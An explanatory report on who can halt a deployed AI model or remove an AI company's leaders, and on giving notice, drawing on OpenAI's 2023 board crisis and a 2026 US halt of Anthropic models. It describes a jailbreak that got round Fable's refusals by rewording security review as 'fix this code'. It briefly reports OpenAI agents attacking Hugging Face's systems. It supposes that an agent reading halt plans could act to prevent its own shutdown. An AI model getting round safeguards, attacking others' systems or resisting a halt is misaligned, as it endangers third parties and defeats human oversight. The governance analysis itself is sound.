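# Emergency power to halt an AI model or remove an AI company's leaders: whom to notify, and when

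## Who can halt an AI model or remove a company's leaders, and what notice involves

Emergency powers over AI companies include ordering an AI model out of use and dismissing the company's leaders. Whoever holds such a power must decide whom to tell first, and how long beforehand. A warning gives opponents time to organise, but acting without one can leave the decision without the acceptance it needs to last. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning, and he returned to the post five days later. In June 2026 the US government gave OpenAI's rival Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, and access returned in stages within three weeks.

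A *deployment halt* makes a model already in use wholly or partly unavailable. The *halting body* is the board, regulator, minister or court that can order a halt or a removal, and the *target* is the company, model or person subject to the order. *Legitimacy* is the belief among those affected that the body had the right to act and acted properly, so that they comply without being forced.

### Who can act

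A company's own engineers can usually cut off a model faster than anyone else, since they control access to it. It is less clear whether they may do so on their own authority. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) distinguishes the power to stop a system from the power to recommend stopping it, and gives the rocket launch as a good example, where every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. OpenAI does not seem to work that way. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, OpenAI staff in June 2026 linked suspicious activity by the company's AI agents to a test then running, and advised that stopping the test "was not required". About 700 agents then attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

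The argument for giving developers an emergency veto is that they see trouble first. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) mostly argues for giving business customers more say over what AI does inside their own firms, but it concedes that a developer may spot a jump in capability, or signs of misuse, that no customer could observe in time. But developers' written procedures for using such a veto are thin. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compared the safety frameworks of leading developers and found none that provides for halting a model already running. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credited one company with a commitment to remove a model from the market "as a last resort", though the company had not said what would trigger the removal or how it would carry it out.

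The board chooses and oversees the chief executive. Stockholders ordinarily elect and remove the directors, as Anthropic explains in describing its own governance. So an outside body with power over board seats must first change the directors, and the new directors then dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive can see the board changing and will probably guess that dismissal will follow.

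At OpenAI, the outside body is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. It appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace any of them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require safety measures, including halting the release of a model that has passed the company's own risk thresholds. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists that power among the commitments the state's attorney general secured. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay and met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain. Both requests concerned unreleased models, and it is harder to ask a company to withdraw one that customers already rely on.

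The Foundation could hardly take OpenAI's leaders by surprise, though, because Altman sits on its board and nearly all of its directors also sit on the Group's board. Kolter is an exception, as is Paul Christiano, a government adviser on AI testing whom the Foundation has since appointed as a director and who has only an observer's seat at the Group. Under ordinary board procedure, a Group director would receive notice of a meeting to remove them.

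Anthropic's counterpart is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a single share that elects a majority of the board, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. The seven co-founders hold another single share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust's original design similarly let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. If the trustees warned the founders of a removal, they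 would be alerting the people best placed to take away the trust's power.

*Article 93*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, lets the Commission, the EU's executive, request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power and fines of up to 3% of global turnover have applied since 2 August 2026, though the Commission calls technical dialogue its first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Perez finds no AI-specific law in the United States that grants a power to halt a running system. American regulators do hold such powers in other fields. For example, the aviation regulator grounded two Boeing 737 models by emergency order in March 2019.

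A minister can fill that gap with a security power written for another purpose, as happened with export control in June 2026. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the likely instrument, an "is informed" letter. Such a letter from the Commerce Department immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company, without the public notice and comment that precede an ordinary rule. The department had already used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

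Courts mostly review what others have done, but they can also act first. A court can issue an *ex parte order* after hearing only the side that requests it. US federal courts can grant one for up to 14 days, with a possible extension, if the applicant shows that irreparable harm would occur before the other side could respond. A court can also protect the target of an order by granting a *stay*, which suspends the order during a challenge.

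### Five things that people call notice

Someone who complains that a halt came "without notice" may mean any of five things.

- *Prior notice*: the halting body tells someone of a decision before it takes effect, whether or not they may answer. Ninety minutes counts, if barely.
- *Consultation*: it asks for someone's view while the decision can still change.
- *Prior hearing*: it gives the target a formal chance to answer the case before the order takes effect.
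- *Public explanation*: it publishes the decision and the grounds for it.
- *Later review*: a hearing, appeal or court case follows once the order has taken effect.

A regulator or board can provide notice, consultation or a prior hearing without providing the others. A regulator might consult a company for weeks about a flaw without mentioning that an order is coming, and a board might tell a chief executive of a dismissal an hour ahead but refuse to discuss it. All three steps give opponents time to prepare, so the need for surprise may be a reason to withhold them. It is not a reason to withhold a public explanation issued with the order or a review held afterward, because neither gives advance warning.

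EU product law has separate rules for notice before and after an authority acts against a product. Under Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the authority must give the company at least 10 working days to be heard before it issues an order. If urgency makes that impossible, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order. The authority must notify the company of any order without delay, state the exact grounds, and explain how to challenge the order and by when. Article 18 does not require the authority to explain the order to the public.

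*Article 94* of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, extends these rights to the makers of general-purpose models. Before the Commission requests a measure, its AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" in which the company can offer commitments, and the Commission can make those binding and close the matter. According to a 2026 regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. It can request measures before any such proceedings open, so an urgent withdrawal need not wait for a hearing.

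### Who might get a warning, and what they could do with it

Deciding on notice usually means choosing which people to tell. Seven groups have some claim to hear early, and each could use the time well or badly.

| Who hears early | What they could do to help | What they could do to hinder |
|---|---|---|
| The target | Fix the fault, correct a factual mistake, shut down in good order | Seek a stay, lobby, move or copy the model, destroy records |
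| Fellow decision-makers | Test the case, supply votes | Leak, stay away to deny a quorum, side with the target |
| Other authorities | Add evidence, prepare matching orders | Claim the case, overrule it, tip off the target |
| Major partners and investors | Keep money and computing power flowing | Withdraw both, offer a dismissed leader a new base, trade on the news |
| Staff | Carry out the halt, preserve evidence, keep other services running | Refuse, threaten to resign, leak |
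| Customers who depend on the model | Switch to another model, bring critical work to a safe stop | Rush to use the model before the cut-off, lobby for exemptions |
| The public | Stop relying on the model, report harm | Exploit the flaw before anyone fixes it |

The body halting a model may have to reassure the company's partners, but those partners may also hold the evidence it needs. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, though its Anthropic stock carries almost no votes. Axios reports that Amazon set off the June 2026 halt by complaining to the Treasury Secretary about a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's stock-market debut, the subject of The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), complicates early notice to investors. In a listed company, an investor who learns early that the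 chief executive is about to leave holds inside information and cannot lawfully trade on it.

The case for warning customers is strongest where a sudden stop is itself dangerous. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the chemical release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut things down in order. A hospital or bank that has built an AI model into its work may be in a similar position. The June 2026 halt affected people who had been using the models to defend computer networks, and it also angered Europeans, according to the think tank CEPA. But a notice sent to millions of customers will also reach attackers. If the reason for the halt is that someone has found a way past a model's safeguards, attackers learn from the notice where to look and how long they have before the halt.

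Some early notice is required. OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its corporate governance, and Anthropic must notify its trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. As published, neither commitment makes clear whether suddenly dismissing a chief executive would require notice.

The AI agent being halted may be an eighth recipient of notice. Perez argues that a sufficiently capable agent, unlike a train or a chemical reaction, can work out how it would be halted and act to prevent it. If so, engineers who plan a halt in messages the agent can read unintentionally give it advance notice.

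### Why halting a model differs from removing a leader

Switching a model off does not damage it, and the company can switch it back on. Fable 5 returned after Anthropic trained a filter to block the bypass that had worried the government. A mistaken halt loses the company money and goodwill, sometimes a great deal of both, but the halting body can undo most of the harm. It can also close the model to only some users or disable one function, and it can set a test that the model must pass to return. All this assumes that customers use the model over the internet and that its weights (the numbers that make it up) stay on the company's servers. An order to the company cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

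A dismissed leader has the time and means to oppose the board. The leader keeps friends on the staff, contacts among the investors, and usually a large shareholding. Each of Anthropic's co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, Lichtenberg reports, and would keep them after losing the job. The leader can campaign to return, or start another company and hire former colleagues. The case for dismissing a leader is also harder to prove than the case for halting a model. Engineers can test a model again while it is offline, but no comparable test will show whether a chief executive misled the board. If the leader does come back, the directors who voted for the dismissal may soon lose their seats. The board's closest equivalent to a temporary halt is to suspend the leader during an inquiry, though the leader keeps the same allies.

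Most of the danger in halting a model therefore comes before the halt, when a warning could prompt the company to go to court or alert attackers to the flaw. Removing a leader remains risky for days or weeks afterwards, and the board then needs the cooperation of staff and investors it had not told beforehand.

### Four views and two disagreements

One view is that the halting body should act without warning and justify itself afterwards, because early notice mostly helps the opposition. Another is that it should hear the target first, except in a real emergency, because a hearing catches mistakes and makes people more willing to comply. Some would have it give *confidential notice* only to the few partners or authorities whose help the halt needs, and bind them to secrecy. Others would publish the *triggers*, or conditions that start a halt, in advance, so that everyone knows the rule without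 knowing when a halt will happen.

These views differ on two questions. One is whether a warning lets opponents defeat a halt. Those who favour surprise think it does. Those who favour a hearing think it seldom does, or that the law can stop the target from abusing the time between the warning and the halt. Supporters of confidential notice think it depends on who is told, and supporters of published triggers think a fixed rule leaves opponents little to dispute when the halt is ordered.

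The other question is whether people and courts will accept a halt that they weren't consulted about. Anthropic's response in June 2026 suggests that a company can accept the government's power to halt a model but object to the procedure. Anthropic complied with the order and, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), agreed that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but objected that this order had not come through a fair and transparent statutory process. Two AI cases are too few to settle either question, so most of the evidence comes from central banks, product-safety regulators, the authorities that rescue failing banks, and stock exchanges, which have faced the same choice many times.

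## OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman without warning, November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and its board had six members. Altman sat on the board, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, chaired it. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors, who did not work for the company: Adam D'Angelo, a founder of the website Quora, Helen Toner, who studies AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. Sutskever and the independent directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

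Early press accounts relied on unnamed insiders, but people involved have since told much of the story under oath. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit purpose, and lawyers questioned most of the people involved in Altman's removal. Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. She did not have to decide whether the board had good reason to dismiss Altman.

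### Weeks of secret discussion

Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got one only after several directors left in quick succession.

In October 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told the independent directors about their own dealings with Altman. Helen Toner, one of those directors, later testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal but a pattern concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). She had given examples two years earlier on The TED AI Show podcast, in *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had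 given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that seemed kinder to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Altman has attributed such criticism to a habit of avoiding conflict.

Sutskever set out his complaints about Altman in a 52-page memo, most likely at D'Angelo's request. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He sent it only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. When Musk's lawyer asked why Altman had not received a copy, Sutskever said that if Altman had known of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a memo about Brockman.

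Sutskever checked little of this. The memo suggested people the directors could interview, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. He had not spoken to those people himself, and testified that "it didn't occur to me."

### From Thursday night to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). That night, Murati found out and Sutskever texted Altman, asking to talk at noon the next day.

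Brockman soon published a timeline, which appears in Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023). At noon on Friday Altman, who was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race, joined a video call. The Japan Times (2023) reported that he had arranged to meet Sutskever and found the three independent directors there too. Sutskever told him that the board was firing him and that the news would go out very soon. At 12:19 Sutskever texted Brockman to ask for a quick call, and at 12:23 he sent the link. Brockman learned that he had lost his board seat but could keep his job at about the moment the announcement appeared on OpenAI's website. Altman therefore had less than half an hour's warning, Brockman had almost none, and the rest of the management team heard afterwards.

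Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, learned of the dismissal only moments before the public did. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the jury that he had no prior knowledge of it, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Even so, he posted that afternoon that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership and "to Mira and the team" (Fortune, 2023).

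Altman flew home to San Francisco. Some of his executives and lawyers gathered at his house, and other advisers joined by phone. Brockman quit. Thrive, a venture-capital firm, had been about to close an investment that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell their shares. Within hours it paused the deal and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned.

Over the weekend the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that the talks ended almost at once. He also said that OpenAI's executives told the directors at a meeting that the company would not survive without Altman, and that its destruction would go against its mission. He recalled Toner replying that letting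 the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission.

Robison (2023) reported that by Sunday Murati was planning to rehire Altman and Brockman. That night Sutskever told staff that Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, would replace her as interim chief executive. The directors said in a statement that they stood by their decision because Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. At about 2:30 on Monday morning Altman texted Murati to ask whether the news was good or bad, and she replied that it was "directionally very bad."

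On Monday 20 November, Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman, and Nadella offered to hire everyone else at OpenAI too. Within days, more than 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, with Murati's name at the top. Sutskever also signed it and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). On Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Of the four members who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on the board.

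The testimony showed that Murati had supplied much of the case against Altman. In November 2023 she had appeared to be a bystander whom the board promoted overnight and who then sided with her old boss. Sutskever also denied a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that he had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer the dismissal. He testified that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way", which still reflects poorly on the board's planning.

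### Did the directors need secrecy?

Toner has defended the secrecy as the only way to reach a vote. On the podcast she said it was clear to all four directors that if Altman had "any inkling" of a move against him, he would "pull out all the stops" to undermine the board before it could act. They therefore told almost nobody except their lawyers. McCauley's trial testimony supports Toner's reasoning. McCauley described "a culture of lying" at OpenAI, in which staff copied Altman's behaviour (Lopatto, 2026). Directors who believed that would not have expected a frank answer from Altman, or much discretion from the people around him.

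The vote count also favours the directors. They had four votes out of six, so Altman needed to win over only one of the four to produce a tie. Sutskever was the most likely to switch, having once told Altman that he supported removing Toner from the board. After the dismissal, with colleagues warning of collapse and Brockman's wife pleading with him at the office, Sutskever changed sides in three days. He might well have done the same before the vote if Altman had had three days' warning. Altman spent more than twelve hours a day on calls that weekend. He might not have fought a warning as hard as he fought the dismissal, but the directors had good reason to expect that he would.

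Secrecy did limit what the directors could find out, though, because they could hardly interview half a dozen executives about Altman's honesty without Altman hearing of it. The memo accused him of misleading Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before the company's deployment safety board, and Sutskever conceded under oath that he had known about this only at second hand. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He thought the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters, and he did not blame secrecy for the gaps.

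After Altman's return, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders in advance, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to address its concerns. It also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith and did not foresee some of the instability that followed.

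OpenAI never published the full report, and the people who commissioned it had an interest in the result. In texts shown at the trial, Altman and Nadella discussed who should join the new board, and Altman proposed that Taylor handle the investigation. The report's conclusion that Altman's conduct did not require removal therefore deserves some caution. Its findings about procedure are more reliable, because Toner and Sutskever have described much the same thing. The review did not establish that a hearing would have changed anyone's mind. The board rehired Altman in November and did not complete the inquiry into his dismissal until March.

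### How much of the failure came from surprise

Microsoft's reaction is the clearest evidence that surprise did damage. "Surprises are bad," Nadella said in an interview that Monday (Fortune, 2023), and he made clear that he wanted OpenAI's governance to change. At the trial he said that a director should have contacted him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and partner, and he called the episode "amateur city". Yet on Friday afternoon, soon after the removal, he had publicly backed Murati, though he may only have been trying to calm customers and shareholders. Still, his complaint about the days that followed was that he could not get clear answers from the directors about why they had removed Altman. Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI investor who sat on Microsoft's board, called around looking for evidence of embezzlement or sexual harassment and found none.

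ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Nadella denied ever demanding Altman's reinstatement and described the job offers as a contingency plan. Whatever he intended, the offers made the staff's threat to leave believable. He also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk.

The board's thin explanation probably did more harm than the surprise. On legal advice, the directors announced only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. WilmerHale later judged the statement accurate, but nobody could act on it. Sunday's statement added that he had undermined their supervision of the company but gave no example. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner, even after leaving the board, wrote only that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company and was not an attempt to slow its work. She did not give examples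 publicly until six months after the dismissal. The directors' original reason for secrecy ended at noon on the Friday, when Altman learned of his dismissal. They had other reasons to keep quiet, including their lawyers' caution and the fact that their main witnesses still worked at the company. Since they had not interviewed the people named in the memo, a detailed public case might also have been refuted within a day.

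Murati, the board's choice for interim chief, could have filled the gap, and the board seems to have assumed she would. Toner testified that Murati would not serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that she showed no interest in telling her team that her own complaints had helped cause it. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports Murati's testimony that she had feared the company "completely blowing up". Field reports that Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts from Sunday evening to Monday morning, in which she told him what the directors were thinking.

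The board prepared poorly. Murati learned of her promotion only the night before, long after she had handed over her evidence, and the directors apparently never secured her agreement to defend the decision in public. By Sunday night they had replaced her with an outsider, which the staff specifically objected to in their letter. The directors' approach to Anthropic that weekend also suggests that they had no second plan. Asking Murati for a commitment earlier would probably have increased the risk of a leak only a little, because she already knew enough to ruin the plan.

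The employees' financial stake would have mattered however the board had announced Altman's removal. Toner said that some of them stood to make a lot of money from the coming share sale, and Thrive had made the sale depend on Altman's return before anyone had much time to ask for the board's reasons. The directors could not remove that incentive, but they might have waited until the sale had closed, which would have meant keeping their plan secret for longer.

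Some of the 750 employees who signed had reasons besides support for Altman or money. Toner said that many employees feared retaliation if they opposed him and he came back. Colleagues called some people who hesitated and implored them to sign. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety.

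All four problems occurred together, so no one can say what effect each would have had alone. But only the surprise was necessary to win the vote. The directors could have drafted a statement with examples and agreed with Murati on what she would say on Friday afternoon, without Altman learning anything. It is harder to say whether they should have called Nadella, because an hour's notice might have spared them his anger, but word might also have reached Altman before noon.

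### How the power to remove leaders has changed since

OpenAI announced its first changes along with the WilmerHale findings. Altman regained his board seat, and three new directors joined. The board adopted new governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, set up more committees, and opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline lets employees complain about a chief executive without relying on a colleague's disappearing email. The announcement did not mention any procedure for dismissing a chief executive.

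In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its operating business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by the Foundation. Removing Altman would be no easier under this arrangement than it was in 2023. Courthouse News reported that in May 2026 the Foundation's board had eight members, and that Altman and all the others except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. If simple majorities were enough, dismissing Altman at the Group would have taken four of seven votes, as narrow a margin as in 2023. Replacing the Group's directors first would have taken five of eight votes at the Foundation.

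The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have opposed the restructuring, and both obtained commitments before letting it go ahead. Under the Delaware terms, the Group's directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. This rule would strengthen the position of a director who sided with Toner in the argument about letting the company fail. But it might not cover a dismissal like Altman's, since WilmerHale found that product safety was not the reason for his.

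If dismissing a chief executive counts as a significant change in corporate governance, the directors would also have to tell Delaware's attorney general before they acted. This could help them, because an attorney general owns no OpenAI shares, has no job there to lose, and would presumably ask for the evidence while the directors could still fill the gaps in it. In 2023, Nadella could ask for the evidence only after the dismissal. California's agreement, reached the same month, likewise leaves the choice of chief executive to the company's directors.

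Anthropic has a duty to notify its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it has described no matching duty on the trustees to warn the founders or investors before they replace directors. The trustees could prepare in private, much as Toner and her colleagues did, but they would be more exposed afterwards than OpenAI's board was. OpenAI's investors had no vote over its board in 2023 and had to rely on money and job offers. Anthropic's founders and employees could use the same pressure, and, if Mowshowitz has read the company's stock-market filing correctly, they also have enough votes to overrule the trust.

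## The US government takes Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too good at breaking into software for general release, so it gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Fable 5, the public version, used smaller AI systems called classifiers to block requests that looked like hacking. Anthropic released both on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and withdrew both that Friday night.

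### From the release to the shutdown

The government knew about the release in advance. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic told officials the planned date several times and that they did not object. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that Anthropic says it had explicit approval. In the weeks before the launch, the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute also helped Anthropic test the safeguards by looking for ways round them. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary scheme to give the government up to 30 days' early access to new models, but agencies had not yet set it up.

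Some officials were already uneasy. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The White House says it had threatened Anthropic with such controls over the telecoms firm, but a source close to the company says Anthropic cut off the firm's access without any threat. Anthropic was also in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

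Amazon's researchers then found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards, and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

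At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving details, according to a source at the company. Both models were still running when the deadline passed at 2:30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on President Trump's instructions, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say that a letter imposing export controls was coming, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. That evening, Amodei told Lutnick that it meant the models could not stay up. "That's the point," Lutnick replied, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

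Anthropic therefore had about nine hours between the demand and the shutdown, and its customers had an evening at most. Nine hours is six times as long as the deadline Anthropic complained about.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The requirement would therefore cover a French engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to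 check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Although the letter did not order a shutdown, the only safe way to comply was to cut off everyone.

The legal basis was weak. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners in general. The Commerce Department had also taken the position in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as the "release" of a technology, and Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights. The government's best reply is probably that a rival can copy a model by training on enough of its answers, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, while Anthropic negotiated. Mowshowitz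 thought that Anthropic would probably win its own case if a judge reached the merits, but that suing would mostly end the chance of a political settlement.

The form of the order also let the department move fast. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, which took less than a day if it began with Jassy's call.

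### Two accounts of Friday

The officials' version comes from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, a White House adviser, whose public statement appears in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's version comes from its own statements and from unnamed people close to the company.

| In dispute | Officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
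| The release | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway | The government knew the date and approved |
| Contact before the letter | Officials spent hours asking the company to act, and used export controls as a last resort | The government first mentioned a national security threat when it set the 90-minute deadline |
| The response | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
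| The evidence | The government ran its own tests | Officials offered only verbal evidence, and the letter contained no specifics |

Much of both accounts could be true. Officials may well have spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable without explaining what the threat was. The accounts directly conflict over when the talks started. An official told Axios that they began early on Friday, while the Anthropic source's account starts at 1 p.m. Anthropic's complaint about missing details fits the first call and the letter better than the whole day, because by Friday night the company had read what it believed was the report behind the order, and it described the technique in public. Under either account, Anthropic had a chance to take Fable down itself and left it running.

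A suspicion about China makes the government's motives harder to judge. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials acted partly because they thought a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that nobody raised this in the talks. Mowshowitz, citing The Verge, thinks people confused this with the earlier trouble over access. If the suspicion did drive the decision, Anthropic spent Friday addressing the wrong concern.

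### The case for the halt and the case against

Anthropic supplied much of the government's argument. It had told the public that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Fable was fit for general use only as long as its safeguards held. Then Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose if the company got into trouble, reported a way to bypass those safeguards. In one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. An official who believed all this had good reason to act before an attack happened. Mowshowitz thinks the government was wrong about the jailbreak, but he offers a fair analogy for its side, in which a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, and the problem is the escape rather than the damage.

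The officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company initially maintained that the issue wasn't real and that it would do nothing. Another said that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. While the two sides argued, the model stayed available to anyone who knew the trick. Mowshowitz agrees with the government on this point. He considered the request foolish, but he thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down first and argued afterwards, because a later request might be a good one and companies should already be in the habit of complying.

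Anthropic responded that the jailbreak had let out nothing dangerous. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and described the method. The researchers gave Fable open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code", the kind of request programmers make every day. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the repairs into scripts that tested them. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could spot the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

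The company had also warned at launch that no safeguards were perfect and that people would find narrow jailbreaks. It argued that if one of these justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. There was no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was, so neither Anthropic nor officials could point to a standard the company had met or failed. This partly supports Anthropic's demand for a statutory process, because a hearing under published criteria would at least have made both sides argue about the same question.

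Anthropic has the better evidence on the technical question, though most of it comes from the company or an expert it chose. The government has published no comparable test. But officials did not need to prove an attack was under way to ask for a short pause, and Anthropic's evidence is a better argument against a long halt than against a short pause to investigate.

### Customers, security researchers and allies

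Two days after the shutdown, security executives and experts wrote to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, asking them to lift the controls. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) counted more than a hundred signatories, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google. They wrote that the order had taken the best tools from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the signatories presumably relied on her comments and their own experience with such models.

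Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the halt used up some of the limited time defenders had before attackers caught up. Alex Stamos, who wrote the letter, said companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States to protect themselves against another halt. A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why the next company would cooperate, since Anthropic had let the government test its model and the government had taken it offline anyway.

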